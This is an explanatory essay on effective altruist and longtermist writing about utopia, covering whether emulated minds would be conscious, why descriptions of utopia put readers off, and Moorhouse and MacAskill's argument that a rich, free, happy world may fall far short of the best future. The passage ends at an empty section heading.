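# Effective altruist and longtermist writing on utopia and whether virtual bliss counts

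## What are these writers asking, and could a life inside a computer count?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good. Longtermists argue that if civilization survives, the people alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, so whatever shapes later lives matters a great deal. Much longtermist writing is about catastrophes that could cut the future short, and a smaller part is about how good the future could be if things go well. Since an advanced civilization might run minds on computers, writers on that second topic also have to ask whether a happy life inside a simulation would count as part of the good.

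In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes about people who exist as software and about why utopias put readers off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the essay "Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia" the same year. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought released Better Futures, a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote two of its essays with Fin Moorhouse. None of these texts contains a verdict on a private virtual paradise that an AI system builds for one person, so any position drawn from them on that case is an inference.

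### Three theories of a good life, and three questions about a virtual one

Theories of wellbeing differ on what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to hedonism, only the quality of conscious experience does. On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On the objective list view, how a life feels matters, but so do goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty.

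Suppose a retired botanist believes that she discovered an orchid, and the belief cheers her every day. In fact her colleagues planted the specimen as a joke, and she dies without finding out. A hedonist would say she lost nothing, because the deception never made her life feel worse. On the preference-satisfaction view she did lose something, since she wanted to discover an orchid, not just to think she had. If she had wanted only the good feeling and never cared whether the discovery was real, she would have lost nothing on the preference view, but she would still have lost something on an objective list theory that includes knowledge and achievement.

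"Does virtual bliss count?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a simulated mind feels anything, whether it matters that its surroundings are virtual, and whether pleasure is enough. A biological human in full virtual reality is clearly conscious, but the surroundings are still artificial. A simulated doctor who treats real patients by video might feel nothing, but if she does feel something, her life contains much more than pleasure. Theories of wellbeing do not specify which things are conscious, so a hedonist will give simulated bliss full value if she thinks simulated minds feel as humans do, and no value if she thinks they feel nothing.

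The most direct passage on simulated surroundings is fiction. In Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Alice has her brain scanned and wakes on a mountainside without her chronic back pain. When a friend asks whether the mountainside is fake, she answers that it is like others she has been to, and that she then went into town, had a meal and met some people. She can no longer hug her old friends, which she compares to having moved to another country. The story illustrates a distinction that the word "virtual" tends to blur, though it doesn't argue for it. Alice's mountain is simulated, but the people in the town are as real as she is. Someone with an objective list view could credit her with real friendships there, but would need a further argument to extend that credit to a paradise with only one inhabitant.

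Two thought experiments raise the question of whether pleasure is enough. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a device that supplies any experiences its user likes. Moorhouse and MacAskill's "happiness machines" are beings in constant bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. The question doesn't arise for simulated minds if they feel nothing.

### Would a digital person feel anything?

In Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* (2021), a digital person is a person who exists as software. The FAQ starts with a computer simulation of a particular human in a virtual environment. The simulation responds to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox as the original would. It needs no body, though it could control a robot or do office work over the internet. Mind uploading, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it, is the easiest way to imagine creating a digital person, but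 the term also covers digital beings unlike today's humans if they have the moral value of persons and are at least as skilled as humans at dealing with their environment.

Karnofsky believes that sufficiently detailed and accurate simulations of humans would be conscious, and for the same reasons that humans are. He offers two thought experiments. One adapts an argument that Chalmers made in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), "qualia" being the philosopher's word for the felt qualities of experience. It goes like this:

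1. Engineers replace a single neuron in Karnofsky's brain with an electronic device that picks up the same signals from its neighbours and sends out the same signals in return. He behaves exactly as before.
2. They do the same to every other neuron, one at a time. His behaviour still does not change, because the inputs and outputs of his brain have not changed.
3. Suppose that his experience grew dimmer along the way. Had he noticed, he could have remarked on it, and a remark is a change in behaviour. The set-up rules that out, so he noticed nothing.
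4. The engineers lift the finished network out of his head and feed it signals directly. They now have a simulation of his brain on a computer, and at no point did he detect any loss.

The philosopher Robert Long (2022), in *Digital people*, presents this as a reduction to absurdity. Anyone who denies that the end product is conscious must hold that the man's consciousness vanished, suddenly or gradually, while he went on describing his vivid experiences as usual. Such a radical split between experience and behaviour seems implausible, which is a reason to reject the denial, but the argument does not show that the split is inconceivable.

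Long himself doubts step 1. The argument covers only a system that does everything the brain did, and it may be impossible to reach such a system by swapping parts. He draws on Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who wrote *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*. Godfrey-Smith argues that neurons are living cells and not just switches. Small molecules diffuse through them, blood flow affects them, and whatever alters gene regulation inside them alters their activity. On his account, replacing neurons with electronics makes the brain's internal workings more and more different, so its behaviour must change too, and the thought experiment depends on that behaviour staying the same. Godfrey-Smith allows that a non-biological material might count if it did everything living tissue does, but he claims that the usual candidates would not.

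Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* makes a different objection, based on vagueness. If consciousness has no sharp boundary, a half-replaced brain may be a borderline case of consciousness, and it is then less clear that anything absurd happens during the replacement.

A stricter position holds that a machine could copy the brain's information processing perfectly and still feel nothing, because only the biological version is conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues that no experiment could ever test this. Every empirical test of consciousness ultimately relies on behavioural reports, and by hypothesis a patient with a perfect chip in a crucial part of the brain gives the same reports as before. This is a serious problem for the strict biological view, but it helps Karnofsky less than it may seem to, because experiments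 cannot refute that view either.

In his other thought experiment, Karnofsky imagines talking to a digital copy of himself that reacts to every situation exactly as he would. The copy says it is conscious, and it still says so when shown proof that it is a simulation, as he would if someone proved the same about him. Karnofsky asks what rational basis he could have for disagreeing when a reasoning process just like his own has reached that conclusion from the same facts. His argument rests on the view that the pattern of information processing in his brain, not the material that carries it out, makes him say he is conscious and gives rise to his observations of his own experience.

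Long accepts this argument, at least for detailed simulations. A simulation can model neurons together with glia, blood flow and neurotransmitters, down to whatever level matters, without needing silicon parts that stand in for neurons. Godfrey-Smith himself grants that a system built from scratch might simulate these activities. Long thinks that if the functions are fully equivalent, equivalent consciousness probably follows.

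A sceptic can still answer with a point Karnofsky makes elsewhere in the same FAQ. He supposes that digital duplicates were not conscious, and observes that they would still believe they were. Their conviction therefore doesn't show that they are conscious. The sceptic must still say what evidence of consciousness a human has that the copy lacks. The natural reply is "the experience itself", but the two sides disagree about whether the copy has that too.

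The replacement argument has two limits that matter for bliss. First, Long notes that even if the argument works, it shows only that the copy is conscious, not that its experience has the same character as the original's; Chalmers has a companion argument for that. Second, the copy has to match the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, and calls a model that merely matches the outputs a "simulation". For example, a language model trained on a person's diary may write in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. In the report's terms, Karnofsky's copy has to be an emulation, so a program that merely says "I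 am blissfully happy" in the right voice would not qualify.

Karnofsky cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers endorsed physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Based on his impression of the field, he expects the vast majority of those philosophers to agree with him about simulations. The 2025 expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* lists gradual replacement among the reasons to think digital minds are possible. Its reasons against include a possible biological requirement and the chance that a theory nobody has thought of yet rules them out. Karnofsky's conclusion seems the better supported view for a true emulation, though real doubt remains, and the support weakens quickly for anything cruder.

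Even if he is wrong and digital duplicates would not be conscious, Karnofsky thinks surprisingly little would change about who runs the world. Unconscious duplicates would be just as productive, and studying them would still teach us about human nature. They could still spread through space and set up lasting communities to protect what they took to be their values. Because there would be so many of them, they would probably determine the long-run future of the galaxy, including how biological humans live in it. The stakes would be lower, he says, if the duplicates' own experiences did not matter. For a hedonist, almost all the value would be lost wherever the population was digital, because nobody would feel the apparent bliss.

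In a part of his post that he calls free-form speculation, Long raises a different worry about numbers, that human-like digital people might be few and the many digital workers might not be conscious. He thinks powerful AI will probably exist before anyone can emulate a brain, and that an AI with no resemblance to a human may do most jobs more cheaply than a simulation that has to model glial cells.

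### Who controls the surroundings

A virtual environment consists of signals that somebody chooses. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky treats this control as the logical endpoint of science and technology, which have always given people more control over their environment. Today a cancer patient suffers even if everyone would prefer otherwise. Digital people who controlled their own environment, or had someone kind in charge of it, could be free of disease, hunger and debilitating pain, and their only material need would be computing power. They could also be safe from violence, because the software would not have to transmit the signal for a punch.

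The same fact gives whoever runs the server almost unlimited power over the people on it. Karnofsky warns that if the law let server owners run whatever they liked, people might experiment on digital copies, force them to work, or release them for anyone to abuse. He does not discuss a private paradise, but on his account its safety would depend on who controlled the server.

The *Digital People FAQ* sketches protections for digital people, in a scenario that Karnofsky admits is skewed towards optimism. They are legal persons and nobody's property. Each one starts with a prepaid contract for running time that lasts at least 100 years from the human original's date of birth. They must know that they are digital. Their first environment must be free of violence and inflicted suffering, and the server owner may not change it significantly without their consent. They also have the right to stop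 existing, and the owner must comply if they ask.

This list has a gap, because the owner may stop running digital people once the contract runs out. They therefore have to earn money for server time, much as humans do for rent. A blissful life without work would need an endowment or a more generous law.

Protections can also disappear, which raises the question of lock-in, where something such as a regime or a set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. Karnofsky argues that digital societies could be unusually stable because their members need not age or die, their environment need not wear out, and designers can build stability in. He imagines a digital community whose government turns authoritarian, repeals basic rights, and reprograms the environment to block any threat to the ruler or reset to an earlier state. Outsiders could still attack the server, but after a period of space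 settlement it might be light-years from anyone willing to do so. The same methods could also guarantee that no dictator ever takes power. He concludes that a future with digital people could be very good or very bad, and that the way it begins could irreversibly decide which.

### Where brain emulation stands

In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that digital people were certainly not possible yet but probably would be one day. He considered neuroscience the hard part and guessed that existing hardware could run the software. He also thought that advanced AI might speed up research enough to make them possible within decades.

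The neuroscience is still the hard part. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. Complete wiring diagrams exist for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced the largest so far, covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. The biggest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Which biological details a faithful emulation needs is also a central, unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so the engineers themselves now treat Godfrey-Smith's point as an open question.

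Hardware has turned out to be harder than Karnofsky guessed. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that simulating a human-scale brain with even the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 AI processors, and that most of the running time would still go to moving data. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, but at 1/120th of natural speed and with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. AI has helped most with tracing neurons. A 2023 estimate put mapping a mouse brain at 17 years and billions of dollars, and Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million.

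In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away, and a human one probably a few decades. Judging when an emulation has succeeded will require care. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) linked a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through an artificial network trained to translate between the two. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly, although no part of its brain was based on a fly's.

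## Why do descriptions of utopia put people off, and does that count against utopia?

Whoever controls a digital person's surroundings could make them almost anything, but few people can readily say what those surroundings should be like. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that most people could list several dystopias but would have trouble naming even one utopia. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky describes looking for serious discussion of much better futures and finding very little. The main anthology he found was nearly all fiction, and the one academic field had its roots in literary criticism. At that field's annual conference, people commonly said they had come because it was nearby, and much of the discussion was about dystopia.

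He thinks descriptions of utopia put people off in large part because utopias are inherently hard to describe in an appealing way. If so, people's dislike of the descriptions may be only weak evidence about whether a good utopia is possible.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky argues that utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict. People get satisfaction from dealing with difficulties, and their friendships often depend on some friction. Jokes tend to be at someone's expense, and people grow close by getting through a bad time together. When he pictures most utopias, he finds little room for hope or fear, and he suspects he is also picturing weaker relationships than the ones he has.

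Descriptions of utopia sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only so many ways of living. Any particular daily routine appeals to a small fraction of readers, and when a whole population follows the same one, it sounds forced on them. He suggests this may be why utopias so often feel totalitarian.

Descriptions of utopia sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something. Most people are also uneasy about a world too different from their own. Karnofsky thinks a description of today's world would have struck most people a thousand years ago as a horrible dystopia, although today's world is probably much better than theirs.

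Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day on average, earn extra leisure by taking the less popular jobs, and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each of these would be an improvement for most people, yet he pictures fake smiles and someone playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. The community also raises children together, frowns on personal thanks, and has counsellors who help members follow a code of behaviour. These details make it less appealing, and by that point it reminds him of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 dystopia.

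Karnofsky is reacting here to Wikipedia's summary of the novel, which lists the customs and leaves out most of what the characters do and feel. Some of the dullness may come from those omissions, since a one-paragraph summary of a happy marriage would also be dull.

*Brave New World* has wealth, peace and advanced technology, and many of its characters insist that life there is wonderful. The state raises every child. A boy remembers with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. The rebel, known as the Savage, claims the right to be unhappy, and accepts that this includes cancer and typhoid. Readers often admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a dystopia, but Karnofsky suspects that such a change "writes itself", because any detailed future already worries people in these three ways and Huxley only had to exaggerate them.

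That explains the novel's atmosphere better than its moral force. Huxley's state deliberately stunts some embryos so that they will grow up content with menial work. This would be wrong in a varied and exciting world too, so the reader's horror doesn't come only from how the world is described.

Some readers of utopian fiction agree that it is dull. *The Utopian Imagination* (2024), a philosophy blog post, argues that the utopian parts of most literary utopias make them boring, while the exciting passages are about familiar kinds of bad things. Karnofsky similarly notes that *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which he considers the most successful utopias today, set most of their action where an advanced civilization meets a hostile one. But readers' boredom is weak evidence that people living in a utopia would be bored, because a summer of good health and easy company can be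 the best of someone's life and still make a poor novel.

Another, less flattering explanation comes from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, which Karnofsky quotes in *Utopia links*. According to Hanson, people who talk about an ideal world name whatever sounds good for society, such as peace and justice, but are barely committed to it. They crave a fight that will raise them above others, and they expect to win. A utopia can't justify many fights. If Hanson is right, better descriptions will not help much, because people want something they cannot all have.

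### Freedom is hard to picture

One way to avoid a homogeneous utopia is to leave the details to the people who will live in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick does this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His utopia is a framework where people form voluntary communities, and anyone unhappy with theirs may leave and start another. The state protects individual rights and ensures that contracts are voluntary. Rory Gillis, in *What if AI development goes well*, quotes the passage where Nozick asks whether one kind of life could be best for everyone on a list of several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and the reader's parents.

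Karnofsky finds this framework more appealing than the detailed utopias, but not very compelling, because without details of daily life it is hard to picture. If the writer adds those details, the utopia starts to sound dull, homogeneous and alien again. He calls this a kind of paradox at the heart of describing utopia.

Karnofsky also recruited several hundred people through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, and asked them to rate the most appealing utopias he had found, along with some of his own. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated one resembled Nozick's. In it, people may do as they like so long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, everyone can afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. This surprised him, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political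 left. A utopia he had written around government got very low ratings.

Single features scored much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, reports that "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all scored 4.5 or higher. This result fits his diagnosis, since a full description gives people more chances to find something they dislike. It also fits Hanson's explanation equally well, because people feel they ought to endorse these features.

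Gillis takes the poll as support for the view that people dislike utopias with no room for different ways of living. It gives some support, but the winning description also promised wealth, friendship and happiness, which anyone might vote for. A version that left out happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which suggests that freedom itself appeals to people. But readers of that version, told that people can do whatever they want, may assume that nobody is short of money.

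An average score of 3.5 could mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that half the respondents gave a 5 and the other half a 2. In the second case, many people would have found a utopia they loved, and the problem would be that they loved different ones. That would favor Nozick's framework much more than general indifference would.

The sample leaned left, which limits how far its ranking applies to other people but probably does not explain the low scores. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues analysed seven datasets collected in the United States and Australia between 2015 and 2023. In the United States, people at the liberal and conservative ends engaged in utopian thinking somewhat more than people in the centre, and in Australia it was more common on the left. A left-leaning panel is therefore unlikely to have been unusually averse to utopian thinking, although people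 who often think about ideal societies may still dislike a particular description of one.

### From a world without cancer to a world unlike ours

Karnofsky responds to this problem by describing a range of utopias, so that readers can look for the point where they would be satisfied. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which isn't exciting, but hardly anyone would object to it. Readers can then remove other things that seem plainly bad, such as hunger and nonconsensual violence. In the most radical utopia, nothing resembles the present and everyone feels maximum pleasure all the time.

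In between, he describes a world where technology has made art and games far more ambitious. A "song" might be a virtual life lasting fifty years, in which the listener falls in love, marries, divorces, and then walks into a bar where a band is playing music that suits the moment perfectly. Players can fight a realistic war in which anyone who "dies" leaves the game. Everybody has food, medical care and control over their own body without having to work. People still compete for audiences, envy each other, argue about taste and fail at things they care about. To get a feel for this world, he recommends television programmes whose plots do not depend on scarcity or violence, such as *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*.

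A more radical version keeps all this but makes nearly everyone much calmer, through meditation and similar practices. Failure hurts less and jealousy is rarer. He admits that this version sounds a little more dull, homogeneous and alien than the previous one. He finds none of these versions fully satisfying, and is more drawn to a further option that lets each person choose among them.

He expects some readers to complain that making games is not meaningful enough, and that they would rather save lives. He answers that most people today do not save lives for a living, and that those who do are not noticeably happier or more fulfilled. This will satisfy a hedonist, but someone with an objective list view could reply that saving a life is a real achievement whether or not it makes the rescuer happier, and that a world without emergencies has lost one kind of achievement. That loss is surely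 worth it, given what emergencies do to people.

The cautious end of the range is the most convincing, because so little has changed there that the improvement is obvious. The range gives less reason to believe that any world could be far better than today's world would be without its worst problems. Carlsmith's essay addresses that larger claim.

### Pizza, bananas and the best moments of a life

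Carlsmith is not much troubled that some utopias sound unappealing. He says that Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery, doesn't sound so bad to him without the child. He worries that most utopias are too small. He calls a utopia concrete if it pictures the good future in specific, usually human-sized terms, as most fiction does. A friend of his, probably at least half joking, hopes to spend the utopian future playing video games on a heap of pizza.

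Carlsmith borrows an illustration from Bostrom, in which the great apes debate whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans can now have all the bananas they want, but an ape who expected only that would have missed nearly everything else about human life. Carlsmith thinks people make a similar mistake when they expect the best future to be the present with its problems removed. He assumes that future people will be able to enhance their minds greatly. He concedes that concrete utopias would have a better chance of being right if human biology and intelligence stayed as they are.

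The alternative is what he calls a sublime utopia, one presented as beyond our present understanding. This avoids the banana mistake but can end up with no content at all. In his example, a heaven where angels sing hymns in the company of your family is concrete, so someone may object that they don't like hymns. Eternal union with God, which no finite mind can grasp, escapes that objection but is harder to look forward to. Karnofsky's freedom-based utopia is vague because he leaves out the details so that people can choose their own, whereas a sublime utopia is vague because nobody alive could supply them.

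Carlsmith's favourite example of the sublime kind is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), which asks readers to treat the best moments of their lives as evidence of what is possible. He builds an argument on the same idea:

1. Some moments of joy, love or beauty are far better than ordinary life, and people forget how good they were once they fade. Since they have happened, life can be at least that good.
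2. Whatever goes on in the brain and body at such times is movement in a direction that people care about.
3. The human brain is nowhere near any physical limit. It runs on about 20 watts, and its signals travel at a few hundred metres per second at most. Small changes in its chemistry already make a great difference to how life feels, and changes in size and structure separate a mouse's mind from a human's.
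4. So brains, or other physical systems that are like them in the relevant ways, could go much further in the same direction, and much better lives are possible.

The first step is sound, but it shows only that a good moment is possible, not that a good life is. Some peak experiences may depend on contrast with what came before, like the relief when a fever breaks, and no one could live in permanent relief. Carlsmith says the length of these moments doesn't matter to his argument, because he uses them only as evidence of what a mind can feel. In a passage that Gillis quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord says that sustaining such experiences might require changes to human psychology that we should approach with caution, though he knows of nothing in principle that rules it out.

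The second step depends on trusting those moments. Carlsmith says they often come with a sense of being more awake, and of seeing the world as it always was. But a trivial thought can also feel like a deep insight. This need not trouble a hedonist, but on an objective list view that includes knowledge, a moment that only feels like insight is worth less than a moment of real insight.

The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the easiest to overrate. We can use physical limits to estimate how much energy or computation a mind could use, but not how much better its experience would be. A mind a million times larger than ours might have joys a million times deeper, or its happiness might level off slightly above that of the happiest human. The comparison between mice and humans helps only if human lives are much better than mouse lives, which is plausible if art and friendship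 count in themselves but less clear if only pleasure does. The best reason to think we are far from the top is that natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this had also produced the best experiences physically possible. Better lives are therefore probably possible, but how much better is far less certain than Carlsmith's comparison of a droplet with an ocean suggests.

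Carlsmith's own best guess is that the argument could fail for a different reason. Perhaps the extraordinary experiences are possible, but humans don't or can't value anything so different in depth and intensity from what they have now. How damaging this would be depends on the theory of wellbeing. If wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, it could defeat the argument. A man who wants only healthy children, a decent job and a garden, and would still want only these after careful thought, gains little from the offer of such experiences. For a hedonist, it makes no difference to how good the life would be, because intense joy is good for whoever has it, wanted or not. Carlsmith hopes that a person who really understood utopia would recognise in it what they had loved in their own best moments. That hope is reasonable, but he offers little argument for it.

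### How much does a failure of imagination prove?

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both think that people's dislike of utopian descriptions is weak evidence against utopia. Karnofsky attributes the contrast between acclaimed dystopias and creepy utopias more to the limits of imagination than to the limits of what is possible. He doubts he can imagine a utopia very well, but he is convinced "at a gut level" that people could build one over time. Carlsmith thinks our inability to picture a perfect society is very little evidence about how perfect a society could be.

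They seem right that off-putting descriptions hardly count against utopia. An observation counts against an idea only if it is less likely when the idea is true than when it is false. If Karnofsky's diagnosis is correct, descriptions of utopia would sound bad even if a wonderful future were possible, so their sounding bad should hardly lower anyone's confidence in one. But an explanation of why utopias sound bad is not evidence that one would be good. For that evidence, Karnofsky relies mainly on the record of past improvement, and Carlsmith on the argument from peak experiences.

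Karnofsky and Carlsmith differ more over how to respond to the discomfort. Karnofsky thinks people are entirely justified in resisting a radically different world if they have not lived through the steps leading to it. He notes that sexual norms have moved some way towards those of *Brave New World*, and he thinks the change has been good on the whole, partly because people who want monogamy can still have it. Carlsmith is more worried that familiar pictures of utopia will make people aim too low.

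Comfort is also a poor guide, because people who move one step at a time can get used to a change for the worse as easily as to one for the better. MacAskill, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, observes that every generation has had members who were confident they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found their mistakes obvious. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to wiser people later. Examining particular complaints makes more sense than trusting or dismissing the whole reaction. Complaints about boredom and sameness may disappear once a world contains many different lives, but objections to coercion, or to the child in Omelas, will remain however well someone describes the rest of the city.

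### The history of utopian violence

Some critics object to aiming at utopia at all, however good it might be. The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Gillis quotes, called utopianism an "all too attractive theory" that leads to violence. The worry is that if paradise is within reach, almost any sacrifice seems worth making, and anyone who resists seems to be keeping everyone else from perfect happiness. Carlsmith accepts that the history of utopianism is terrible. He quotes the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that once the dream starts to come true, people turn up who are in the way, and the rulers of paradise build a small gulag next to Eden.

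Karnofsky replies that he doesn't see why this danger belongs to utopia in particular, since people with strong views about today's laws also think the stakes are high and worth fighting over. He rejects the idea that the end justifies the means, whether the end is near or far away. This is a good principle, but the reply doesn't account for how large the stakes of utopia are. Karnofsky says that losing a glorious future would be "a special kind of tragedy" and that people should care about this far more than about the immediate victims alone. The more someone believes is at stake, the harder it will be to keep a rule against using terrible means.

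Carlsmith replies that the worst fervour comes from believing that your own movement is finally building paradise. He does not want people to spend much time working out what utopia looks like, and would leave that to a wiser and safer species than we are now. For now, he says, the main task is to protect the possibility of utopia, which means living, loving and working in the present. Without a blueprint, there is no approved way of life for dissenters to violate. But a movement could still persuade itself that it alone was protecting the whole future and use that to excuse a great deal, so Carlsmith's restraint also needs Karnofsky's rule about means.

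Karnofsky does not want a blueprint either. He expects the world to get better through many separate decisions, with some people trying a change and others refusing it after seeing the results. If many people became extremely calm, for example, others might decide that calm had made life less interesting and choose to stay as they were. He thinks a future reached this way would be far better than any utopia a reader could now imagine. This depends on people being able to reverse their choices, and a digital society whose ruler can reset it to an earlier state would take that ability away.

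## How close would a rich, free and happy world come to the best possible future?

If the gradual improvement Karnofsky hopes for goes well, it might lead to the "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025). In this world, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

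Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a common-sense utopia, a rich, free and happy world, could be worth only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve. Many people would see little left to improve in such a world, an attitude Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism" and think is probably wrong. An easygoing liberal wants people to live the lives they choose and doesn't much mind what they choose, so she thinks wealth and freedom are basically enough.

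### Measuring a future with a gamble

They measure "a tiny fraction" on a scale from 0 to 1. Extinction with no morally valuable successor scores 0, and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A eutopia, or near-best future, scores at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future scores at least 0.5.

Gambles define the values between 0, for extinction, and 1, for the best feasible future. A future is worth 0.6 if it is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. If someone thinks a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than that gamble, they value it at more than 0.6.

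On this scale the easygoing liberal seems sensible, because trading a guaranteed paradise for a gamble with a roughly even chance of extinction sounds mad. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view is not intuitively obvious. They add that a person can judge the gamble better and still think it wrong to take that risk on everyone's behalf.

A future's value on this scale also depends on a person's attitude to risk. Someone might believe the best feasible future would contain a thousand times as much happiness as common-sense utopia, but still think that no prospect with more than a 10% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On this scale, she values common-sense utopia at 0.9.

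In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses this scale to compare raising humanity's chance of survival with improving the future it has if it survives. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that its future, if it does, will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He had put that average below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, later moved close to 10%, and then settled on 5 to 10%. The figure averages over every way a surviving civilization might turn out, including futures where people deliberately aim for the best, so it isn't an estimate of how good common-sense utopia would be.

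If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures average 10% of the value of the best feasible future, then removing all risk of extinction would gain 2% of that best value (20% of 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much. These are the gains from solving each problem completely, and MacAskill concedes that improving surviving futures is probably harder than preventing extinction.

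The comparison also becomes less useful if survival is unlikely. The LessWrong post *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely I* points out that if humanity did survive in that case, it would probably be because of something strange, such as an AI-enabled coup or a collapse of civilization. Such worlds are hard to plan for, and the same event might wipe out the effects of today's efforts.

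### Why one flaw could cost so much

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with evils such as slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. They think we are living through a moral catastrophe too. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other values would name other failures. An opponent of abortion would point to over 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality and alienated workers.

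This is good evidence that people can overlook enormous moral errors, but weaker evidence about common-sense utopia, where by definition there is no war and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several errors that could remain even there, while the inhabitants were perfectly satisfied. A hundred billion people might be far too few, if extra happy lives make the world better and there is room for vastly more. Contented digital workers might be somebody's property, which could be wrong in itself. If they could vote instead, they might soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might also have the wrong theory of wellbeing, and so create happiness machines when it shouldn't or fail to create them when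 it should.

To show how one error can do so much damage, they model the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One very low factor makes the whole product low. For example, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

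With five factors, the average score on each is still 0.5, but the average value of a future is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034 and one at the 99.9th about 0.48. The essay calls the 99.9th percentile the "best feasible" future here, and only about 1.6% of futures are mostly great, meaning they reach at least half its value. Elsewhere the essay uses the 99.99th percentile. By that definition, the best feasible future is worth about 0.64 and the share of mostly-great futures falls to about 0.6%.

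The result depends a great deal on the number of factors, as a direct calculation shows:

| Number of factors | Average value | Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

The result also depends on the five factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about population and freedom. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would be mostly great.

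The model's result depends most on multiplying the five scores. If the value of a future were their average instead, about 62% of futures would be mostly great. The model therefore illustrates the pessimistic conclusion more than it supports it, and the conclusion depends on whether a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Sometimes it can't. On the total view in population ethics, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, or its size times the average, so a huge population with no wellbeing is worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that a life that is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer to the median life than to the best. That is plausible, but a median life is still worth a lot, so the example supports something between multiplying and averaging.

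They also offer a psychological reason why eutopia seems closer than it is. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they could fix one thing, then find more to want once they have fixed it. Inhabitants of a much better world might likewise see plenty of room for improvement. But it isn't obvious whether to trust the earlier judgment or the later one. A man who longed for a house by the sea and is dissatisfied once he lives there may have learned that the house was never as good as he imagined, or he may have stopped appreciating it.

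### If value grows with resources

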